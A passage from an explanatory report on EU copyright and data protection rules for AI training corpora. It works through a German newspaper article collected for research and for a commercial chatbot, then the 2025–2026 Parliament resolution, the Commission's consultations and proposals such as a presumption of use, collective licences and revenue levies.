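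Companies can also train outside Europe, where it is disputed whether EU opt-outs apply. Location helped Stability AI in a London case, where Getty Images dropped its claim about training in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. But no large developer appears to have announced that it moved training out of the EU because of copyright. US companies already had most of their data centres at home, so training there is weak evidence that they were avoiding European law.

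Meta's multimodal Llama models are the clearest case of models withheld from Europe. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release the upcoming models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta did not license the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 (September 2024) or Llama 4 (2025) to people or companies based in the EU. Axios reported that Meta was concerned about data protection law and its own use of European users' posts, not the AI Act. In 2023, Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard by some weeks after questions from the Irish data protection authority.

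These decisions are on record, though the companies' reasons are harder to check. Apple also delayed AI features in Europe in 2024, but it cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so the delay is not evidence about the effects of rules on training data. In September 2024 Meta organised an open letter, with Spotify and other companies, warning that Europe would miss out on AI unless regulators gave clearer answers on data. The disagreements between authorities showed that the uncertainty about data was real. But the companies making the prediction wanted looser rules, and Meta could influence whether it came true by choosing where to release its models.

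### One news page, collected twice

Suppose a German regional newspaper publishes a free article about a fire in a bakery. The article names the baker and a neighbour who went to hospital with burns. The newspaper's robots.txt file blocks all crawlers. A public university in Germany wants the article for research on language models and local news, and a German company wants it for a commercial chatbot.

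The university may copy the article under the research exception, which applies even if the publisher opts out. The company can't use the general exception because the newspaper has opted out, so it must skip the page or buy a licence. The table shows the case where it buys one.

| Step | University | Company | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the page | Permission: research exception; research as a public task for the personal data. Record: address, date, purpose | Permission: licence; legitimate interest for the personal data. Record: licence, date, balancing test | Whether private research institutes should skip blocked pages that name people |
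| Store it | As long as the research and its verification require, with suitable security | As long as the licence allows and the purpose requires | When a research project that keeps producing new models ends |
| Deal with the names | Replace them if the study works without them. Record: the method | Replace them and delete the injury. Record: the filters and their tests | Whether the company may rely on the search engine cases for health details its filters miss |
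| Train | Permission: research exception. Record: which version of the corpus | Permission: licence, if it covers training. Record: amount of text per source | Whether training is mining in every respect; what permission memorised passages need |
| Share the corpus | With research partners and people who check the work, but not the public | Only as far as the licence allows | Whether partners in other countries may make their own copies |
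| Release the model | Copyright policy and public summary if it goes on the EU market | The same | Whether a company may build on the university's model |

Public authorities can't use legitimate interest for their official tasks, so the university relies on its public task of research, which needs a basis in national law. The GDPR lets it keep personal data longer for research if it applies safeguards. German law also permits research with health data where the need for it clearly outweighs the neighbour's interests. The university has to write that assessment down, and a study of newspaper style probably doesn't require identifying who was burned.

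A licence from the newspaper gives the company only copyright permission, and only for the rights the newspaper owns. If a freelance photographer took the picture of the fire, the company should check whether the newspaper can license it for training. The company must also inform the people named in the article, at least through a public notice, and the university usually must too.

The general exception probably doesn't let the company download the article from an old Common Crawl release. The release may contain the article from before the newspaper added its block, but the download would be a new copy made after the opt-out. The company also can't get the article from the university's corpus, because German law lets the university share copies only for joint research and quality checks.

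If the newspaper had not opted out, the company could copy the article without a licence. Under German law, the company would have to delete the copy once it no longer needed it for mining, and it still could not publish the article.

The last row of the table may matter most in practice. Suppose the university publishes its model's weights and a start-up builds a product on them. The university copied the article lawfully for research, and the start-up never copied it. But if the model has memorised the article, the Munich court's reasoning suggests that installing the weights makes a new copy that no mining exception covers. The start-up's position is much stronger if the model has memorised nothing. Letting companies benefit from research copies could encourage them to leave the copying to universities, and no court has yet said where the limit is.

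### Sharing a corpus so that others can check it

Scientists can repeat a training experiment only if they have the same data. LAION argues that openness also makes datasets safer, and its own history supports the argument. Thiel could find the illegal links because anyone could download the table. A company's secret dataset may contain the same material without outsiders knowing.

But developers who publish their data take on a legal risk that secretive competitors avoid, because people can see whom to sue. Kneschke could identify his picture in LAION's public table, while Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles. The public summary reduces this difference only slightly, because it doesn't list individual pages.

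Langlais and colleagues describe what happens to open projects after complaints. Books3, a collection of pirated books used to train many models, went offline after a takedown notice. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew it to avoid a legal dispute about its training text. A takedown notice also removed MATH, a widely used test of mathematical ability, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In each case, other researchers could no longer repeat earlier work. The rightsholders' complaints may have been justified, especially the one about Books3, but they fell on small groups that had disclosed their data.

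Dataset builders have found several partial solutions. The Apertus team publishes the programs that rebuild its training data from existing public corpora. Others can check every filter, but they can rebuild the data only as long as those corpora stay online. Similarly, LAION's links stop working when pictures disappear from the web. LAION asks users of its new version to identify themselves, which limits who gets the data but not what they do with it.

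A builder can also publish a list of web addresses, dates and hashes without the text. The newspaper could then find out that the university had copied its bakery article, and another researcher could check that an archived copy matched the university's. The list can still contain personal data, for example if the article's address includes the baker's name.

Openly licensed corpora come closest to solving the problem, because their compilers can publish the full text. They have to include the authors' names and licence terms, which is easy for a dataset, but nobody yet knows how to do this for a chatbot's answer that draws on thousands of texts. The licences cover only copyright, so compilers still have to deal with personal data. Pleias replaced phone numbers, email addresses and similar details with invented ones. The standard version of its software recognised phone numbers in only 55%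 to 60% of the texts that contained them. Pleias raised this to 85% by adding its own search patterns, so some real numbers are probably still in the published corpus.

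## 2025 to 2026: the proposals for a new copyright law on AI

The rules that dataset builders have adapted to may change again. Since 2025, the European Parliament, more than half of the EU's governments and many creators' organisations have called for new legislation on AI and copyright, and the European Commission is preparing a proposal. Nearly all of those calling for legislation want AI companies to pay creators, but they disagree about which creators should be paid and whether developers should have to ask creators for permission before using their work.

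### How Parliament arrived at its resolution

Parliament commissioned a study from the law professor Nicola Lucchi at the request of its legal affairs committee, and *Generative AI and Copyright – Training, Creation, Regulation* was delivered in July 2025. Lucchi found that the exceptions for text and data mining do not fit AI training well, and recommended uniform opt-outs, transparency duties and fair licensing models.

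Axel Voss, a German conservative who had steered the 2019 directive through Parliament, drafted the committee's report that summer. He wrote in the explanatory statement to the final version, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), that perfect, comprehensive solutions are probably out of reach by now. He suggested a "General Copyright Protection Regulation", modelled on the GDPR, so that lawmakers would not have to step in every five or six years to protect copyright against new technologies. He also wanted to avoid creating more obstacles for European AI developers, because they already lag far behind.

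On 10 March 2026 the full Parliament adopted a resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The resolution kept the committee's requests almost word for word. Parliament cannot propose legislation, so the resolution is not binding and only asks the Commission to act. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI and copyright*, reported that members had sided with the cultural sector against the technology companies. That describes the tone fairly, but the requests are more mixed.

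### What Parliament asked for

In the preamble, the European Parliament (2026) says that AI companies must provide "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content" they trained on. Of its demands, this one would change the most for corpus builders. The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) could receive the lists and notify rightsholders. A poet whose small website is left out of the public summary would then be told that a company had used her poems.

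The numbered requests are milder. They call for "source documentation", a better summary template and rules that protect trade secrets, whereas the preamble says that merely naming the content used reveals no trade secrets. Paragraph 12, the main request on disclosure, is also garbled (it refers to models "placed accessing on the market"), so it is hard to tell exactly what a developer would have to disclose.

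An itemised list is more practical than AI companies suggest if each item is a web address. Olmo 3's final mix contained 3.15 billion web documents. At 100 bytes per address, the list would take up 315 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But an address doesn't identify the freelance photographer whose picture appears on the page, or the novelist a blogger quotes at length.

Paragraph 24 asks the Commission to propose a presumption of use. If a provider has not fully met the transparency duties "set out in this resolution", courts would assume that it had used the claimant's work, and the provider would have to prove otherwise. The quoted phrase seems to make the itemised list part of the duty again, because the resolution sets out the duty in most detail in its preamble.

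Parliament wants voluntary licences, including collective ones, at negotiated prices. It also asks the Commission to look for a way to pay immediately for past uses where no licensing market existed. It rejects a global licence that would let AI companies train on everything for a flat-rate payment.

In paragraph 5, Parliament asked for an opt-out, meaning that rightsholders should have a working way to exclude their content, but training would not always need prior permission. Paragraph 6 is stricter about retrieval. A chatbot that fetches a newspaper article to answer a question should have the publisher's express consent.

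In paragraph 16, Parliament takes a side in the dispute about models trained abroad. It says that EU copyright law should apply to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and that models which don't respect that law should be barred.

The resolution takes no clear position on whether all this requires a new law. Paragraph 2 calls current copyright law insufficient and asks for an additional legal framework, but paragraph 15 asks for an urgent assessment "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". Members who disagreed about legislation could therefore each find something in the text to support, which may help explain the large majority.

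### The Commission's reply and its consultations

The European Commission answered in writing and made few commitments. It said it was reviewing the Copyright Directive and would look closely at the effect of the mining exceptions. It would "explore the need" for measures to make licensing easier and for other ways to give rightsholders the information they need to enforce their rights. It would also consider whether current law can limit the damage when chatbots' answers replace visits to news sites.

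The Commission's reply lists paragraph 24 in a heading but never mentions a presumption of use. It discusses licensing but not payment for past training. It also does not respond to paragraph 16, so the Commission did not say whether it thinks EU copyright law should apply to models trained outside the EU.

The Commission then collected opinions twice, first through a call for evidence from 13 May to 25 June 2026, and then through a more detailed consultation of rightsholders, AI companies and others from 29 September to 3 November. The consultation covered AI, the piracy of live events, payments to musicians and record producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The questionnaire, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright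 environment*, has separate pages on licensing and enforcement and on AI imitations of performers. The Commission had still not promised a law.

Observers had expected a targeted proposal in early 2027, but the date now looks slightly later. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission plans a legislative package touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027. The passage on digital policy in the *Commission work programme 2027* (European Commission, 2026), dated 4 November, announces a "digital transformation package" and support for creators but does not mention copyright.

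A law proposed in the second quarter of 2027 would not bind anyone for years. The last reform took almost five years from the proposal to the deadline for member states to put it into national law. At the same pace, a new directive would take effect around the start of 2032, though a regulation would be faster. The Court of Justice will probably rule long before then in the Google case on which Szpunar advised, and its ruling may change what the Commission thinks it has to fix.

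National governments want new copyright rules quickly. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported eleven such governments on 17 November. Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) reports that there were fifteen by the culture ministers' meeting three days later, including France, Poland and Spain. Collecting societies welcomed this as an "important signal", according to Schlinger's *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (2026).

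Fifteen of the 27 governments are exactly enough for a qualified majority in the Council, provided they also represent 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France, Spain and Poland alone make up just over half of that population. But the fifteen have only asked for a proposal as soon as possible, which is easier than agreeing on one. On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen countries, again led by Germany, had made a more specific appeal for rules that oblige AI companies to pay creators.

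### What the options would mean for a single page

The options are easiest to compare by what each would let a company do with a freely accessible web page if the owner has opted out, and if the owner has not.

| Option | Owner has said nothing | Owner has opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Copy | Skip, or buy a licence |
| Prior permission | Skip, or buy a licence | Skip, or buy a licence |
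| Presumption of use | Copy | Skip, and keep proof of having done so |
| Voluntary collective licensing | Copy | Skip, or buy a licence from a collecting society |
| Open Future's levy | Copy; pay when selling access to the model | The same, because the opt-out no longer counts |
| German payment for output | Copy; pay when the system generates content | Skip, or buy a licence |
| Official opt-out register | Copy after checking the register | Skip, or buy a licence |
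| Wider research exception | No change for companies | No change for companies |

### Asking permission first

Authors' organisations want AI training to require the author's permission, rather than being allowed unless the author objects. In *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), the German umbrella group Initiative Urheberrecht demands an opt-in, payment and effective enforcement. Lawmakers could introduce an opt-in by excluding generative AI from the general exception for text and data mining, as Poland's withdrawn draft law would have done.

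The main argument for this is fairness. GEMA (2026), which represents composers and lyricists, told the German parliament that AI companies had mostly trained on authors' works without consent or payment, and that the results increasingly compete with those authors. Under an opt-out, the injured party has to take precautions, and most of the artists surveyed in 2024 had never heard of robots.txt.

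AI companies reply that nobody can ask 40 million site owners, most of whom have no interest in selling anything. In the five countries that Lawenda surveyed, only 1.3% of sites had refused AI training in machine-readable form. Under an opt-in rule, the other 98.7% would count as refusals too. A French start-up would have to begin with something like Common Corpus, whose 2 trillion tokens equal about 13% of the amount used to train the Apertus models. OpenAI could also afford to license content from the large newspapers, so a rule meant to restrain the biggest companies might leave them with fewer competitors.

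The large number of owners is a weaker argument against paying them than it seems, because Google's advertising network already pays a share of revenue to many small websites on standard terms, without negotiating with each one. But those websites had to sign up, and under a similar system AI developers would have to do without texts from owners who didn't. Such a system would also attract people who post texts they don't own.

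Italy's AI law of September 2025 confirms that developers may mine works for AI under the 2019 exceptions, and makes it a crime to mine works in breach of them. The United Kingdom proposed a similar exception with an opt-out in December 2024, but dropped it as its preferred option after artists protested.

### Presuming that a developer used the work

A presumption of use would keep the exceptions but shift some of the burden of proof to AI developers. The Hungarian publisher Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles. Under Parliament's plan, it would first have to show that Google's disclosures were incomplete. The court would then presume that Google had trained on the articles unless Google produced evidence that it hadn't. If Google lost, it would also pay the publisher's reasonable legal costs.

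In December 2025, French senators introduced a bill under which a court would presume that an AI company had used a work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible, unless the company proved the contrary. One such indication would be a chatbot continuing a novel in its author's words. An author would have to do more under the French bill than under Parliament's version, because she would need to find such an indication. Parliament's presumption depends on the company's documentation, so an author could benefit from it without any sign that the model was trained on her book.

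Even if a court presumes that a company used a page, the company can still rely on the general exception if the page's owner had not opted out. The presumption would therefore mainly help owners who opted out and suspect that a company ignored them. Parliament states in the preamble that the presumption would trigger all the legal consequences of infringement. This could suggest that the company would also lose the exception, but a presumption about facts doesn't remove a legal defence.

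AI companies object that it is difficult to prove they did not use a work. A developer with good records can do so without much difficulty by searching its training corpus for the claimant's text, but it may no longer have the corpus. The general exception lets companies keep copies only as long as they need them for mining, so a company that complies could delete the evidence that would clear it. It could keep a list of addresses, dates and hashes instead, but an exact hash would not reveal a slightly altered copy from another site. A law that presumes use would therefore need a rule on keeping copies as evidence.

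The presumption poses less risk to builders of open corpora, since anyone can search their data before suing. It might even give them an advantage over competitors that keep their data secret. A developer who trains on someone else's corpus would want whoever compiled it to keep records too.

### Licences from collecting societies

A collective licence saves a developer from negotiating with each author. A society such as GEMA offers one contract for all its members' works and divides the fees among the members. Parliament wants voluntary agreements of this kind for each sector, open to individual creators and small companies, with support from the EUIPO. For the press, it suggests presuming that a society represents every publisher for AI uses, unless a publisher prefers to license individually.

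That presumption resembles extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society may license the works of people who never joined it. The Copyright Directive already allows countries to introduce such schemes, provided that rightsholders can withdraw their works. Spain published a draft decree for a scheme covering AI training in November 2024 and dropped it about two months later, after many authors objected to a society licensing works they did not want in any training corpus.

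Collective licensing works best for songs, books and newspapers, which have societies with long lists of works. No society represents the members of a motorcycle forum, for example. A developer could therefore buy every collective licence in Europe and still need the general exception for most of the web. The European Commission says that any new measures should let creators earn money in a way that respects the market value of their works, but nobody knows the market value of a single forum post. It is probably close to zero, even though a billion posts together are worth a lot.

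### Two designs for a levy

This mismatch is the main argument for a levy, which would charge AI companies based on their revenue and pay creators without tracing individual works. The French developer Mistral called for a European content levy in 2026. In November the think tank Open Future published a detailed version of the proposal.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) would require companies to pay if they commercially supply access in the EU to models trained on publicly available content. A company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that business into a single fund, wherever it was based and wherever it had trained the model. In return, it could train on all publicly available content, because opt-outs under the general exception would no longer apply. Universities and developers who release open-source models would pay nothing until someone supplied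 the model commercially.

Collecting societies would distribute most of the fund, and authors and performers would be guaranteed a share of this money that they could not sign away. A fixed share of the fund would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters, whose material AI companies also use. Keller (2025) had already argued in *Beyond AI and copyright* for looking beyond infringement and asking how to sustain the sources of information that AI draws on.

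The scheme would remove most of the work that opt-outs create for corpus builders. They would no longer need to check robots.txt for copyright reasons, read terms of use or work out how opt-outs affect old Common Crawl releases. Data protection law would still apply, so developers might have to skip many of the same sites under the EDPB's draft guidelines.

Authors would lose the right to refuse training on anything they publish openly, though the present rules would still apply to retrieval. Open Future answers that rightsholders could keep control by using paywalls, since paywalled content would remain outside the scheme and available for licensing. A newspaper can do this, but a photographer whose pictures appear on a magazine's open website cannot. Publishers would also have a new reason to close their sites to ordinary readers, which would leave less for crawlers to collect.

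The levy also conflicts with Parliament's resolution, which opposes a global licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment. The levy is a share of revenue rather than a fixed sum, but neither depends on whose works a company used or what their owners would have charged.

The German government's plan keeps the opt-out. Cornelißen's description relies on a news agency's report because the government had not published the paper. AI companies would pay when their systems generate content that competes with human works, such as texts, music or videos. Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightsholders who let developers train on their works for free. Those who opt out would negotiate their own licences.

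The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, explained the reasoning in a speech on 9 November. A payment for output would be due even if no particular work was recognisable in it, so authors would not have to prove that a model had trained on their work. EU law would also apply to content generated in the EU, wherever the training took place. Hubig pointed out that in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, a Munich court had applied US law to training in the United States.

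Both designs avoid the dispute over foreign training by charging for something that happens in Europe. Open Future's does so more securely, because selling access to customers in the EU is much harder to relocate than generating content. If someone in Berlin requests a song, a company could argue that it generated the song on a server in Virginia. The German plan also has to define competing content, which is easy for a pop song but, as Cornelißen notes, quite unclear for computer code. Open Future has yet to settle how to count the use of a model that a company never sells separately, presumably including one built into a free search engine.

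Academics have proposed similar arrangements. The Berlin law professor Katharina de la Durantaye recommends a levy that collecting societies would pay out to rightsholders, so that artists receive part of the revenue from generative AI. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben 2026) contrasts the trend towards individual deals with the possible advantages of collective payment. Creative Commons also wants a levy, but only for a general fund to support the open information ecosystem. Its proposal expressly excludes a right to remuneration, so nobody would have to calculate what each author is owed.

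### How €20 million might be divided

Suppose an AI company earns €1 billion a year in the EU from selling access to its model and spends €20 million on content. The protected text on the open web comes from one national newspaper group (10%), 1,000 regional newspapers (20%) and 100,000 individual authors (70%). The figures are invented, as is the assumption that collecting societies pay by amount of text.

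With individual licences, the company pays €15 million to the newspaper group and €250,000 to each of 20 regional papers, a total of €20 million. Open Future's levy raises the same amount at a rate of 2%, and in this example 30% of it goes to libraries and similar institutions. In the German version, the newspaper group opts out and keeps its €15 million licence, and the company pays the other €5 million for output.

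| Recipient | Individual licences | Open Future's levy | German version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Newspaper group | €15 million | €1.4 million | €15 million |
| Each regional newspaper | €250,000 for 20 of them, nothing for 980 | €2,800 | about €1,100 |
| Each individual author | nothing | €98 | about €39 |
| Libraries, museums and public broadcasters together | nothing | €6 million | nothing |

The newspaper group would oppose Open Future's levy, although it could still sell licences for content it keeps behind a paywall. Individual authors would do better under either levy, but €98 a year before administrative costs is too little to live on. Many would not collect it, because a collecting society has to find the people it pays, and someone who posted under a username in 2005 is unlikely to register.

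The example assumes that the company pays the same amount in all three columns. Under a levy, lawmakers would set the price, and the company would get legal certainty for the whole open web, while licences would give it permission from 21 publishers. That probably explains why Mistral asked for a levy. Mistral is also a European company, and its American competitors would pay the levy at the same rate on their sales in the EU.

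Larger AI companies have been less enthusiastic. Trade bodies such as CCIA generally want to keep the general exception as it is and avoid new payments, which they say would slow the use of AI in Europe. The German government partly shares this concern and, according to Cornelißen, warns in its own paper that new rules could make the underlying models more expensive or harder to get. AI companies would probably pass much of the cost of a levy on to their customers, including European businesses.

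Creators' representatives answer that AI companies depend on new human work and would eventually run short of fresh text if writers gave up. Farchy and Blain (2025), in an economics report for the French culture ministry, discuss how models can degenerate when trained on synthetic data. The representatives' argument is plausible for journalism, which goes out of date quickly. It is less convincing for poetry, since a model's performance would hardly suffer if fewer people published poems. It also leaves open how high a payment would have to be to keep people writing.

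Some participants in this debate have a financial interest in it. Meta funded an economic study by the Lisbon Council, the think tank that published Quintais's brief on foreign training. On the other side, the collecting societies that promote payment for output would administer the money and deduct their costs from it. Cornelißen traces the German idea to a November 2025 talk by Robert Staats, a director of the writers' society VG Wort, who said it was his personal opinion, but found no proof that the government took the idea from that talk.

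### An official register of opt-outs

Parliament wants the EUIPO to manage a register of works that their owners have excluded from training. The register would use a small number of standard formats, be simple and cheap to use, and could refer to existing lists. The Commission's study has found such a register technically feasible. Writing it into law would require developers to consult it.

How much the register would help developers depends on whether refusals made outside it still count. Parliament calls the register a "comprehensive tool" for compliance, but it also says that a new system must not override refusals that rightsholders have already expressed. Developers would therefore have to check the register in addition to old robots.txt files and terms of use.

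AI companies would prefer a register of refusals that lets them safely use any work not listed. Authors' groups fear that people who don't know about such a register would lose their protection. The likely compromise is to treat a listing as proof of refusal but draw no conclusion from a work's absence.

### A wider exception for research

Researchers have asked to be able to copy, keep and share data without a separate legal analysis for each country. Creative Commons proposes a broad research exception that every member state would have to adopt, and that neither contracts nor technical locks could override. It would not restrict commercial involvement, so universities could work with companies. It would also let researchers make the datasets they mined available to the public, so that others could reproduce the results.

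The last point would matter most for corpora. The university that collected the bakery article could publish its whole corpus instead of sharing it only with research partners and people who check the work. Projects such as Apertus would no longer have to rely on other people's copies staying available.

Publishers have good reason to worry about a corpus that anyone can download for research, because companies could download it too, and a publisher who had opted out would find its whole archive on a university server. The proposal's defenders can answer that a company would still need its own permission to train on the files. That requirement would be hard to enforce without better disclosure, so the researchers' request is easier to accept alongside Parliament's transparency rules.

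As a compromise on commercial use, Parliament asks the Commission to ensure that research is not restricted, and that research organisations can exploit their results commercially once they have obtained "adequate authorisations" from rightsholders. This concedes little to organisations that train language models on billions of pages, because they would still have the original problem of getting those authorisations.

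Communia, the public-domain association, has defended the 2019 compromise for AI training, including the opt-out, since 2023. Communia and Creative Commons object to a general opt-in because requiring permission for every use of a text by a computer would also affect a historian who counts words in old newspapers or a volunteer who builds a spelling checker. AI companies rarely make this argument. Authors' groups can reply that a wider research exception would cover the historian. That exception would still leave out the volunteer, who belongs to no university, and it is uncertain whether a private person's project counts as scientific research. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more* points out that EU legislation has given research special treatment for over 30 years with little formal definition of it.
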